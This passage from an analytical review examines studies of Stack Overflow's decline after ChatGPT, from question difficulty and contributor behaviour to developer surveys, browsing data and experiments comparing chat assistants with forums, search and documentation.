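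That rise is small compared with the change in the share of advanced questions, which more than tripled. The two measures can differ because a hard question, such as one about a fault in a server's configuration, may involve no branching code. But code complexity could also rise without the problems getting harder, if people were pasting in code that an assistant had written. The evidence that questions became harder is fairly good, but the size of the change is much less certain.

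### Subjects with plenty of data

Han and colleagues call a subject "data-rich" if Stack Overflow already had many questions about it before ChatGPT's release. Language models of that time were trained heavily on the site, so they should have been best at those subjects. The researchers grouped Python questions by 50 topics that software found in the text, and separately by the tags users had chosen. The ten largest topics, which included loops and the numerical library numpy, began with about 35% of questions. The ten smallest, which included specialised data systems such as Kafka and Databricks, began with about 8%. After the release, the large topics' share of questions fell and the small topics' share rose. The most and least common tags followed the same pattern.

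Some of this might have happened without ChatGPT. Subjects chosen because they were the most popular in one period will often decline afterwards, and a new tool starts out rare before it spreads. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the topic analysis on the years 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. This is good evidence that the change in topics was more than the normal turnover of technology. However, they report the check only for topics, so it doesn't test whether questions were already getting harder, and readers have to request the details.

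One of their examples, the tag for OpenAI's programming interface, shows why turnover still matters. The tag grew almost 19-fold, from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total. Assistants may have known little about the interface, but the tag also grew because many developers had started building products with the interface.

Han and colleagues then combined the two measures and estimated how much the weekly trend in each level's share changed after the release:

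| Change in weekly trend (percentage points) | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 20% of tags | −0.13 | −0.14 | +0.26 |
| Least common 20% of tags | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.24 |

They conclude that the decline in easy questions was almost entirely in data-rich subjects. The table supports this less than they suggest. The estimates for basic questions are nearly the same, −0.13 for common tags and −0.11 for rare ones, and differ mainly in that the second is too imprecise to be significant. Rare tags make up only about 0.2% of all tag uses, so a weekly sample of 210 questions would contain just one or two questions with such a tag. Basic questions may have declined at about the same rate in both groups. Even then, most of the lost easy questions would have come from data-rich subjects, because nearly all questions have common tags.

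The comparison between languages is stronger evidence that existing data mattered. All 30 languages lost questions, and after three years the total was about 80% below the level projected from the earlier trend. Questions fell faster in languages that had more of them before ChatGPT, and this earlier volume accounts for 23% of the variation in the rate of decline. This fits del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' result for languages with many GitHub projects, a quite different measure of how much code a model could learn from. Code complexity also tended to rise more in the bigger languages, but that relationship wasn't statistically significant.

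### Combinations of tags that nobody had used before

Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University sorted questions by novelty. They count a question as novel if its tags have never appeared together before, which usually means that someone is combining tools in an undocumented way. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they analysed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions with existing tag combinations fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month.

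If 10,669 questions are 13.4% of the existing kind, there were about 79,600 of those a month at the start, and the same calculation gives about 42,900 novel ones. Novel questions therefore rose from roughly 35% to 39% of the total, averaged over the months the estimate covers. Their share was 40.9% seven months after the release, the highest between 2020 and 2023.

The number of novel questions grew in this study, unlike in Han and colleagues' work. Moderation and a general loss of interest in the site do not easily explain this growth, since either should have reduced both kinds of question. The growth is also surprising because each combination can be new only once, so fewer obvious ones should remain over time.

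A novel question isn't necessarily hard, though. A beginner can attach an unusual set of tags to a simple problem, and the new tag for each version of a language makes many ordinary questions count as novel. Sharma describes what remains for people as the space "where problems haven't been solved before", but a count of tag combinations can't establish that.

### A larger share of a much smaller total

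The number of advanced questions on Stack Overflow has fallen, even though their share of all questions has grown. According to Han and colleagues, the share rose from 15% to 53.8%, a factor of about 3.6. With that increase, the number of advanced questions would have held steady if the total had fallen by 72%, but the total fell by much more.

The table below applies the Python shares to the whole site, which assumes that other languages changed in the same way. The totals are 109,120 questions for November 2022 and 3,862 for December 2025, as counted in January 2026, the same month Han and colleagues collected their data.

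| Level | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 36,500 | 260 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 58,200 | 1,350 | −98% |
| Advanced | 16,400 | 2,080 | −87% |
| All questions | 109,120 | 3,862 | −96% |

(The levels don't add up exactly to the totals, because the published shares don't add up to 100%.)

The site lost about seven of every eight advanced questions and 139 of every 140 basic ones. Cornelißen later found a higher count for December 2025, 4,166, but using it would add only about 160 advanced questions.

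Advanced questions seem to have declined at about the site's pre-ChatGPT rate through 2024, then much faster in 2025. If the advanced share rose in a straight line over the three years, which roughly fits Han and colleagues' description of a continuous increase, the yearly totals imply about 16,700 advanced questions a month in 2022, 14,800 in 2023, 11,800 in 2024 and 4,400 in 2025. A steady fall of 15% a year, the site's rate before ChatGPT, would have left 14,200 in 2023, 12,100 in 2024 and 10,300 in 2025.

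On this rough estimate, advanced questions fell by about 29% over 2023 and 2024, almost the same as the 28% expected from the site's earlier rate of decline. The claim that assistants replaced easy questions but not hard ones was therefore close to true in those years, but not in 2025, when advanced questions fell by more than 60%. Better models and coding agents are the obvious explanation, though people with hard problems also have less reason to post on a shrinking forum.

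Sharma and Li's result is also out of date. Their data end in 2023, when developers were asking over 40,000 novel questions a month. In September 2026, Stack Overflow received 969 questions in total, fewer than the monthly increase in novel questions that Sharma and Li measured.

### Habitual askers and habitual answerers

Questions also disappear because particular people stop posting, and they may have been answering other people's questions too. Kim and colleagues followed 926,739 users from a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. Among users with at least ten posts in the first year, the researchers classified 11,324 as habitual askers ("consumers") because at least 80% of their posts were questions. They classified 20,650 as habitual answerers ("producers") because at least 80% of their posts were answers. About 95% of all users had posted too little to classify.

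After the release, habitual askers asked slightly fewer questions and posted more answers. Their average immediately rose by 0.175 answers a week, from about 1.1. Habitual answerers averaged about 3.8 answers a week at the start of the study, but by its end they were posting roughly a quarter fewer than expected from their earlier trend. The number of questions they asked didn't change significantly.

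The averages appear to cover only people who were active in a given week. Users with fewer than ten posts in a whole year still average about one question a week in the results, which is possible only if weeks without posts are left out. Such an average can rise because occasional contributors stop posting, so it is not enough to conclude that ChatGPT turned askers into answerers.

Kim and colleagues' breakdown shows that this happened. Of the habitual askers, 2,802 answered questions both before and after the release, and their average barely changed, from 2.77 answers each to 2.75. Another 4,506, who had averaged 1.83 answers before the release, stopped answering. Only 611 started, and they averaged 2.36. Multiplying this out gives about 16,000 answers from habitual askers before the release and 9,100 after it, a drop of about 43%, even though the average per person who answered went up.

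Another problem is that Kim and colleagues sorted people by their activity in the year ending on the day ChatGPT came out. Someone who answered unusually many questions in that year would probably have answered fewer in the next one anyway, so some of the drop among habitual answerers should appear at that date even without ChatGPT. The researchers tried other thresholds for sorting people, but that doesn't remove the problem. Repeating the analysis with a pretend release date a year earlier, as Ibrahim and Zaki did for Reddit, would show how large this effect is.

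The results on accepted answers are less exposed to this, because contributors were not grouped by how often their answers were accepted. Before ChatGPT's release, about 34% of answers from habitual askers were accepted, compared with 40% of those from habitual answerers. At the release, the rate for habitual askers fell by 2 points and kept declining, while the rate for habitual answerers rose by 2.3 points. These changes are modest, but they widened the gap between the groups by more than 4 points.

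Kim and colleagues considered whether question difficulty or competition could explain the results. Habitual askers and habitual answerers both took on more hard questions, so difficulty can't explain why only the askers did worse. Both groups also faced fewer rival answers by the time they posted. That should have helped everybody, which makes the askers' decline more striking, but it may partly explain why the answerers did better. The remaining possibilities are that habitual askers were posting more mistakes, perhaps copied from ChatGPT, or that people had come to trust established names more.

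### Did the experts leave?

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months for a working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. According to the university's press release, which The Daily Blog reprinted as *AI drives experts from online community*, less established contributors tended to leave first. Departures among high-reputation contributors then sped up and steadily closed the gap, while departures among the others didn't speed up in the same way.

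Some news reports took this to mean that experts left in greater numbers. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), for example, reported that the most skilled users were leaving disproportionately, although it also said that less established users left first. Experts can leave at a rising rate that is still lower than the newcomers' rate. In an invented example, 4% of newcomers leave every month, while the rate for experts climbs from 1% to 3%. After 17 months, half of the newcomers have gone but only 29% of the experts. The trend among experts is still worrying, because in a few more months they would be leaving as fast as newcomers, and they take much longer to replace.

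Ching explains the loss of expert contributors by "signal compression". A good answer used to show that its author knew the subject. According to Ching, now that anyone can produce an answer that looks similar, experts get less credit for their effort and stop contributing, and those who have invested the most in their knowledge lose the most.

If that were the main reason, askers would probably find it harder to tell experts from everyone else. But Kim and colleagues found that askers favoured habitual answerers more than before, at least in the first year. The two results could both hold if experts care more about credit from later readers. An asker can accept only one answer, while upvotes from later readers can add to an expert's reputation for years, and those readers were visiting less. Experts may also have left because there were fewer interesting questions, because they were tired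 of correcting machine-written answers, or because of the conflict that led to the moderators' strike in 2023. A rising departure rate doesn't show which of these reasons mattered. According to the press release, the acceleration began in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year.

*When Generative AI Devalues Quantity Signals* (2026) examines experts in a similar position on HackerRank, a site where programmers solve exercises partly to impress employers. After ChatGPT made it easy to submit many solutions, these users put less effort into volume and more into difficult problems rather than simply withdrawing. Stack Overflow's habitual answerers likewise wrote fewer answers and took on more hard questions. However, they depend on other people to ask those questions, whereas HackerRank can supply as many hard exercises as its users want.

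### How far the studies of people agree

Studies differ on who left first. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises Burtch, Lee and Chen's finding as a decline mainly among newer users with few ties to the community, while experienced contributors stayed. INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* reports that Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell at every level of experience.

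Burtch, Lee and Chen's data stop in March 2023, so their result fits Ching's account, in which newcomers left first and experts followed. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data run only until the end of May, which leaves little time for experts to follow. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. An expert who goes from ten answers a week to five and a newcomer who goes from two posts to one have both halved their activity, but neither has left. If so, experts reduced their activity early and many left later. This is also consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that habitual answerers posted less and less over the first year.

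### Who is left to answer the hard questions

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of these communities, and found that people still use them for questions that are complex or ambiguous, or where trust matters. Many of the people asking will have tried an assistant first, so a volunteer who pastes the question into another assistant is unlikely to help them. A growing share of the remaining questions therefore needs somebody who knows the subject.

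Losing experts does the most damage in rare subjects, which have been gaining share on the site. Suppose each specialist has a 20% chance of seeing a given question in time. If a popular language goes from 50 specialists to ten, the chance that at least one of them sees the question falls from almost 100% to 89%. If a rare subject loses the same proportion, going from ten specialists to two, the chance falls from 89% to 36%.

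However, a small forum is easier to follow. At about 32 questions a day, the rate in September 2026, one person could look at all of them. If the two remaining specialists each had an 80% chance of seeing a question, at least one of them would see it 96% of the time. So whether hard questions still get answers depends as much on how often the remaining experts visit as on how many there are.

There is little evidence on this, and most of it is early. Among the questions each group answered, Kim and colleagues found no significant change up to November 2023 in the share left without an accepted answer. This is mildly reassuring, but it excludes questions that nobody answered, where a shortage of specialists would show first. Da Silva and colleagues found that the share of questions with no answers was already rising in the months after ChatGPT's release, when most experts had probably not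 yet left.

Experts also ask some of the most valuable questions. In the year after the release, 3.3% of questions from habitual answerers had a tag that was new to the site, compared with 1.9% of those from habitual askers. Kim and colleagues interpret this as experts moving towards new topics, but these tags first appeared after the release, so the figures can't show whether experts' questions changed. Experts may always have been the first to run into problems with new tools. If so, each time an expert leaves, the site loses some of the first public questions about new technologies, as well as answers to other people's questions.

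## What developers say they do: the surveys of 2024 to 2026

Most of the evidence on where developers look for help once they stop posting questions, and on whether they still read the old answers, comes from surveys, because question counts cannot measure either. The largest surveys are Stack Overflow's own, run every year since 2011. The latest, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries.

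### Search engines and assistants side by side

In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16,664 people, just over half of the sample, said where they look for answers. Of these, 83% chose "Search online" and 70% chose "Ask an AI agent". The shares add up to 153%, so at least 53% chose both.

Both labels are vague. People who search may read only Google's AI-written summary and never visit a page written by a person, and Stack Overflow complains that these summaries don't bring people to its answers. "Ask an AI agent" probably also covers ordinary chat assistants, because 63% of respondents who use AI reported using chatbots and 66% reported using coding agents.

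Sixty-four percent of respondents said they visit Stack Overflow less for simple questions, and 16% said they visit more to check the sources of AI answers. The announcement doesn't give the question's exact wording or the number of people who answered it. People who visit less for simple questions may still visit as often for hard ones, so the 64% doesn't show how much total visits changed.

The announcement also says that people look for specific answers from colleagues (72%), in the code (63%) and in documentation (60%). These figures come from a section on trust and context at work, and seem to concern an employer's own software, which a public forum could rarely explain, so it would be a mistake to rank them against the 83% and 70%.

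### Learning with AI, and with everything else

In 2025, documentation was still the most common resource for learning to code, at 68%, ahead of Stack Overflow at 51% and AI tools at 44%, according to Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025).

In February 2026 Stack Overflow ran a smaller survey that it had designed with OpenAI, and almost 900 users answered. *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 64% of them used AI to learn, compared with 44% in 2025 and 37% in 2024. Who chose to answer is a bigger concern than chance, which would move such a figure by only about three points either way in a random sample of 900. Stack Overflow invited people to take part in a post about AI and learning, *Are you learning with AI* (2026), which asked whether AI was "a replacement or a multiplier". That may have attracted people who already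 used AI, whereas the annual survey covers topics from job satisfaction to databases.

Only 1% of the February respondents used AI alone, while 58% used it with technical documentation, 54% with other online resources such as search and forums, and 50% with Stack Overflow. The company concludes that developers are adding a validation step to their learning, not replacing their old sources. The figures show only that the same people use both kinds of source, not that anyone opens the documentation to check what an assistant wrote. A developer who asks an assistant about Python every day and once read a page of a database manual could count towards the 58%.

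Stack Overflow also reports that developers now learn from fewer places, but a changed questionnaire is a more likely explanation than a sudden change of habits. About 49% used eight or more resources in 2024, 9% did in 2025, and 7% did in February 2026. Almost all of that drop came in a single year, and people who didn't use AI reported fewer resources too. The company had to adjust the 2024 answer options to match the later ones.

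The February survey also asked where people turn first when they want to learn something:

| Career stage | Turn to AI first | Use AI at work every day |
|---|---|---|
| Early career | 36% | 68% |
| Mid-career | 39% | 59% |
| Experienced | 29% | 56% |

Experienced developers are about as likely to start with technical documentation (30%) as with AI. No group has a majority that starts with AI, although the company writes that less experienced developers are "mostly turning to AI first". The three groups total fewer than 900 people, so the gap between early-career and mid-career developers is too small to be meaningful, and even the gap of seven to ten points between them and experienced developers is uncertain. That larger gap is plausible, because experienced developers often know which manual covers a problem and roughly where to look, while beginners may not know what the problem is called.

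### Many readers and few contributors

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 82% of 32,661 respondents said they visited the site at least a few times a month. Stack Overflow also asked how often they participated, meaning how often they "ask, answer, and vote or comment on questions". Of the 32,183 people who answered, 31% had never done any of these things and another 37.5% did so less than once a year. Only about 10% took part at least a few times a month, and some of those may only have voted.

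The survey included about 26,900 regular visitors to Stack Overflow. The whole site received about 9,100 questions in an average month of 2025, or roughly one for every three regular visitors in this sample alone.

Most developers can therefore keep consulting the site's archive while almost nobody posts, because people ask a new question only when the archive doesn't solve their problem and they have no easier place to ask. This fits how respondents ranked what they most wanted to do on the site: reading and voting on comments came first, opening a page from a search or link came second, and answering a question came sixth.

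However, the 82% doesn't show that developers read Stack Overflow as much as before, because someone who used to open it ten times a day and now opens it three times a month still counts as a regular visitor.

### Trust, and a question that changed

In 2025, more respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools (46%) than trusted it (33%). In 2024 it had been the other way round. The table combines figures from the annual surveys, the February survey and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*:

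| Share of respondents who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI to learn | 37% | 44% | 64% (February survey) |
| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI tools | 43% | 33% | different question |
| Distrust the accuracy of AI tools | 31% | 46% | different question |

A change in the answer options can't explain much of the change in trust between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Stack Overflow says in its review of the two surveys that a neutral option introduced in 2025 redistributed some of the answers, but trust and distrust add up to only 74% in 2024, so about a quarter of respondents must already have given some other answer, slightly more than in 2025.

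The 2026 survey instead asked how much people trust "the output from AI tools or AI agents" as part of their workflow. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16% trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions, 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trusted it for important decisions as well. Twelve percent did not trust it for most work tasks. The results page combines the first four answers and reports that 87% had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year".

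Most of that increase probably comes from the wording. Suppose a developer finds that assistants are often subtly wrong and checks everything they produce. This person might have ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. There were many such developers. In the full results of Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey* (2025), 66% complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". The 31% may also be a copying error, because the published trust figure for 2025 was 33%, while 31% was the share who distrusted AI in 2024.

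Answers to other questions suggest a much smaller recovery. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools rose by about two percentage points between 2025 and 2026, and the share with an unfavourable view rose by about one. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* describes a survey of 1,100 people in April 2026. In it, 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents, down from 57% in 2025. The share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59%.

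There is less evidence on how people check AI answers. In 2026, 93% of 13,945 respondents considered it important that AI cites its sources, though this includes 14% who called it only "somewhat important". This doesn't show how often they open those sources, and developers can often check code by running it, without a forum or documentation.

The 2025 survey came closer to measuring behaviour. In it, Stack Overflow asked how often people visited its site because AI tools had caused problems that took extra time to fix or understand. About 35% of 30,751 respondents gave this as the reason for at least some of their visits, but more than half of that group said it accounted for less than half of their visits. Stack Overflow writes that the 16% who now visit more to check sources is "less than last year". If it means less than this 35%, it is comparing a change in how often people visit with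 a reason for visiting.

Stack Overflow also changed its question about AI use. Until 2025, it asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process", and in 2026 it asked whether they used AI tools or agents in their "role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The survey also stopped asking whether people were developers by profession, so Our World in Data now counts those who create code as a primary part of their job. A chart of AI use over time therefore combines two somewhat different groups.

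### Who answers, and what the company sells

Stack Overflow still recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so regular visitors are surely more likely than other developers to answer, though nobody knows by how much. This matters most for questions about the site itself. If regular visitors were four times as likely to answer, a survey in which 82% of respondents were regular visitors would mean that only about 53% of all developers were.

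Most respondents are also long-time users of Stack Overflow. In 2025, 77% had used it for six years or more and only 2.6% for less than a year. Someone who learned to program with ChatGPT and never needed a forum would seldom hear about the survey. The results therefore probably overstate how many developers still use Stack Overflow. They may also understate how many turn to an assistant first, because that habit was more common among less experienced people in the February survey.

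The number of responses also fell by 37%, from 49,009 in 2025 (ADTmag, 2026) to 30,903 in 2026. If the missing people are mainly those who gave up on the site, the remaining respondents are more loyal to it than those in 2025, and changes in the percentages will understate the decline.

Other people can also skew the sample by recruiting respondents. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) asked participants to share the survey "far and wide". *Stack Overflow 2026 Developer Survey is live* (2026), a post on the Rust programming language forum, urged readers to take part so that Rust could keep its streak as the most loved language. Someone replied that many of the questions were irrelevant and mostly about AI. People tired of AI may stop halfway, and only 46% of respondents answered the question on trust.

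JetBrains, which makes code editors, faces the same difficulty with its own customers. According to its *Developer Ecosystem 2025 Methodology* (2025), the company also recruits through paid advertisements on social networks and through referrals, and uses those responses as a baseline for weighting the rest. The percentages on Stack Overflow's 2026 results page are unweighted shares of the people who answered.

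Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the results. It licenses its archive to AI companies as "verified" knowledge that makes their models more trustworthy, and sells a product that organises knowledge inside companies. Both are easier to sell if developers distrust AI and want human-checked sources, and the company sometimes presents its findings to suit that interest. In its 2025 press release, it said that three quarters of users "don't trust AI answers". But that figure comes from a question about why people would still want to ask another person for help if AI could do most coding tasks. When asked directly about trust in the same survey, 46% reported distrust.

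This interest doesn't explain everything the company publishes. It has little to gain from reporting that 64% visit less for simple questions, and its exaggeration of the rise in trust works against its own sales pitch. OpenAI, which sells assistants, also had an interest in the February survey. The survey's main finding, that people learn with AI and human-written sources together, suits both companies.

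### Surveys from elsewhere

*Results from the 2025 Go Developer Survey* (Kulesza, 2026) covers 5,379 responses, collected in September 2025, from developers who use Go, a programming language that Google maintains. The Go team recruited them through its blog, social media and random invitations inside two popular code editors, so they did not need any connection to Stack Overflow. Google sells AI tools, but the survey's results are not especially favorable to such tools.

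Of these developers, 53% used AI tools daily, and 29% had used them only a few times or not at all in the past month. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers reported daily use. The questions differ a little, but the close agreement suggests that the way Stack Overflow recruits respondents doesn't distort its figures on AI use very much.

Respondents to the Go survey used AI more to find information, such as how to use a particular programming interface, than to generate code, and they complained much less about the tools when using them this way. More than half said their main problem with AI tools was code that didn't work. Developers can therefore distrust AI-written code and still use AI heavily for answers. Most of Stack Overflow's trust questions don't distinguish between these two uses.

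Many developers surveyed elsewhere also distrust AI output. In the Solidity Developer Survey, which covers a language for programs that run on blockchains, 88% of respondents used AI at least monthly and 45% distrusted its output, close to the 46% in Stack Overflow's survey. The Solidity survey had only 640 complete responses, and its respondents may be unusually cautious because their programs often handle money.

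### What people's browsers recorded

Browsing records don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) used records from Comscore, a market research company that tracks the desktop browsing of a panel of American households. They found 2,041 panel members who began using a chat assistant between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted someone as an adopter after three consecutive weeks with at least one visit to an assistant. They then used difference-in-differences to compare people who had adopted an assistant with people who adopted one later.

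The number of searches changed little at first. From about 20 weeks after adoption, people made 21.7% fewer searches than they otherwise would have, or about seven fewer a week from an average of 33. Searches phrased as questions fell by a third. Searches for only a site's name did not fall significantly, which makes sense because the assistants of 2023 rarely provided links.

Visits to Stack Overflow fell much further, but the estimate is very imprecise. Only 287 of the adopters used the site enough to include. According to the tables of Padilla and colleagues, they averaged 0.94 page requests a week before adoption and 0.65 fewer afterwards, a drop of 69%. The standard error is 0.345, so the result is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a small increase to an impossible fall of more than 100%. Visits to Wikipedia and Reddit did not change significantly,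 which matches what Burtch, Lee and Chen found for posts on Reddit.

The panel covers household computers, so it probably misses much of what professional developers look up at work. The timing of adoption may also matter, since a student who starts a programming course might start using ChatGPT and Stack Overflow at the same time, then drop Stack Overflow when the course ends. Padilla and colleagues adjust for people's overall online activity, using visits to email, shopping and news sites, but that adjustment would not account for a change specific to programming.

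Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) study the same question in *Beyond Search*, a preliminary draft that uses Comscore records up to 2024. In slides on the project, Firullo (2026) reports that people visited more websites after adopting an assistant and did not abandon search engines. Someone can search a fifth less without abandoning search, and can visit more websites overall while visiting Stack Overflow less, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

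The same distinction reconciles the browsing records with the surveys. In Stack Overflow's question about where people look for answers, someone who searches 30 times a week counts the same as someone who searches once. If every developer cut their searches by a fifth and their visits to Stack Overflow by two thirds, the share who search online would still be 83%, and most regular visitors might still be regular.

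## Assistant against forum, search and documentation: the experiments

To test whether chat assistants help developers more than older sources do, researchers have given people the same programming problems and let some ask a chat assistant while others used Stack Overflow, a search engine or documentation. Surveys and browsing records show only where developers go for help. The experiments are small, and the ones from 2023 used far weaker models than those of 2026.

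### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

The most direct comparison comes from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Which is a better programming assistant?*. They recruited 44 computer science students, gave each a task that suited their skills, and then randomly assigned them to ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. Everyone had an hour and could use no other website for help. Three tasks were algorithm exercises, one required software libraries that extract text from images, and two asked students to repair faulty code. These are the average scores out of 100, with the number of students in brackets:

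| Task | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm: matching strings | 72.0 (5) | 0.0 (5) |
| Algorithm: longest subsequences | 15.8 (5) | 0.0 (4) |
| Algorithm: counting primes | 28.3 (3) | 15.0 (3) |
| Library: text from images | 56.2 (3) | 27.4 (3) |
| Debugging: largest rectangle | 70.0 (4) | 90.0 (3) |
| Debugging: wine classifier | 61.7 (3) | 78.3 (3) |

Liu and colleagues call the differences significant but report no statistical test. ChatGPT's lead on algorithms is still unlikely to be due to chance. On the first two exercises, nine of the ten ChatGPT users scored above zero, and none of the nine Stack Overflow users did. However, all three exercises came from public practice sites, so ChatGPT may have been trained on solutions to them. The Stack Overflow group also could not use a search engine, which is where developers normally start.

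Stack Overflow's lead in debugging is much less certain. On the rectangle task, the four ChatGPT users scored 0, 90, 90 and 100, while all three Stack Overflow users scored 90. Without the zero, ChatGPT's average would have been 93. On the wine task, the scores were 45, 60 and 80 with ChatGPT and 55, 80 and 100 with Stack Overflow, and that gap could easily be due to chance. The lead could still be real, as seven ChatGPT users complained that to fix code they hadn't written, they first had to understand it.

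On the algorithm exercises, ChatGPT users got a program running sooner, after 16 to 25 minutes on average compared with 31 to 55 for Stack Overflow users. They then spent longer correcting it. On the prime-counting exercise, they submitted their final version about ten minutes later than the Stack Overflow users, although Liu and colleagues write that the ChatGPT group was ahead at every stage.

There was no clear difference in time on the library and debugging tasks. The one-hour limit may have hidden a difference, because the average counted a student who never found a bug as having taken 60 minutes.

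### An assistant in the editor against a search engine

In *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding*, Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2023) compared an assistant with the usual alternative, unrestricted web search. Each of the 32 participants did one task with a search engine and another with an assistant built into the code editor. The assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, had access to the code on the screen and could explain a highlighted passage at the press of a button or answer typed questions.

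Participants received working code that used an unfamiliar library, either for drawing charts or for displaying objects in 3D, and had 20 minutes to make four small changes to it. One change was to make a rabbit sit upright on a chair. Nam and colleagues avoided the best-known libraries, partly because those would have given the model an unusually large advantage.

People completed significantly more changes with the assistant than with search. Nam and colleagues describe the gain as 0.47 more sub-tasks, but 0.47 is a coefficient from a type of model that normally works in logarithms, so it probably means that people completed e^0.47 ≈ 1.6 times as many, or 60% more. They completed about two each with the assistant, which would imply about 1.3 with search. On this reading, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% more to more than twice as many.

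The experiment found no significant difference in the time people took per change or in how well they understood the code afterwards. The time estimate is too imprecise to mean much, since the assistant could have made each change almost two minutes faster or slower. But people could also finish more changes without being faster at each one if the assistant mostly helped them past problems they would otherwise have given up on. Timing only completed tasks would miss that benefit.

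The gain was significant for the 16 professionals, most of whom were researchers, but not for the 16 students. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but their questions did differ. For one of the chart tasks, it helped to know the library's name for a slice of a ring, "annular wedge", as it would with a search engine. Several professionals used the term in their questions. No student did, although it appeared several times in the code in front of them.

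### Wrong answers and the readers who miss them

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and checked the answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. In more than half of these, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question.

This test was strict, because one wrong statement made an answer incorrect. The accepted human answer was the main standard for correctness, so the study has no human error rate to compare with the 52%.

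Errors were more common where ChatGPT had less training data. It got 45% of popular questions wrong and 58% of unpopular ones. Its error rate was 47% on questions from before its release and 58% on later ones. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that easy questions disappeared mostly from subjects with plenty of existing data. Question type made no significant difference. ChatGPT was wrong on 55% of debugging questions and 52% of conceptual ones, which is another reason to doubt that it was especially weak at debugging.

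Kabir and colleagues then showed 12 programmers, mostly students, pairs of answers without saying which came from ChatGPT. The programmers could run the code and read documentation, and got through about five questions each in 20 minutes. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Many said that the thorough, well-organised explanations had convinced them.

Readers preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's, it was wrong in 77% of cases. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so this figure would have been about 63% if readers had chosen without regard to correctness. They made too few choices for the difference to mean much, but those who chose ChatGPT's answers don't seem to have done so because the answers were right.

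*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (Kabir, Hassan and colleagues, 2023), by a separate team, found nearly the opposite preference. The team asked 30 Java developers to compare unlabelled answers, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 203 of 300 ratings. The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. The questions in this study came from 130 discussions that programmers had found useful enough to cite in their own code, whereas the sample of 517 deliberately included obscure and recent questions. ChatGPT was much better at explaining a familiar problem than at fitting a solution to a particular program. When the same team asked it to change an existing Java file, it succeeded in only 22 of 48 cases.

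The error rates are for GPT-3.5 and should not be applied to current models. The rate at which readers miss errors may have fallen less, or even risen, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the strongest experiment on learning, conducted at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as working while they wait for data.

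All the developers received instructions, starter code and usage examples, and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant next to the editor. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had access to their code, and could write a complete, correct solution if asked. The trial therefore measures what an assistant adds to documentation and search. The model's age matters less than in the earlier experiments because it could already solve both tasks.

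In the first task, developers wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. They had 35 minutes for both tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Then, without AI, they took a 14-question quiz that tested whether they could find bugs, read code and explain the library's concepts.

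Anthropic's summary of the trial gives average times of about 23 minutes with AI and 25 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly seven minutes faster with AI to three minutes slower, so the trial doesn't rule out a time saving. Four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the true gap is probably larger than two minutes.

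The assistant's effect on learning was clearer. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67% (p = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. By a rough calculation, the confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen developer without AI would outscore a randomly chosen one with it about 70% of the time.

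The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI had more errors to fix. The median developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors concerned Trio itself, such as calling a function without waiting for its result, and fixing them meant learning the ideas that the quiz tested. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately.

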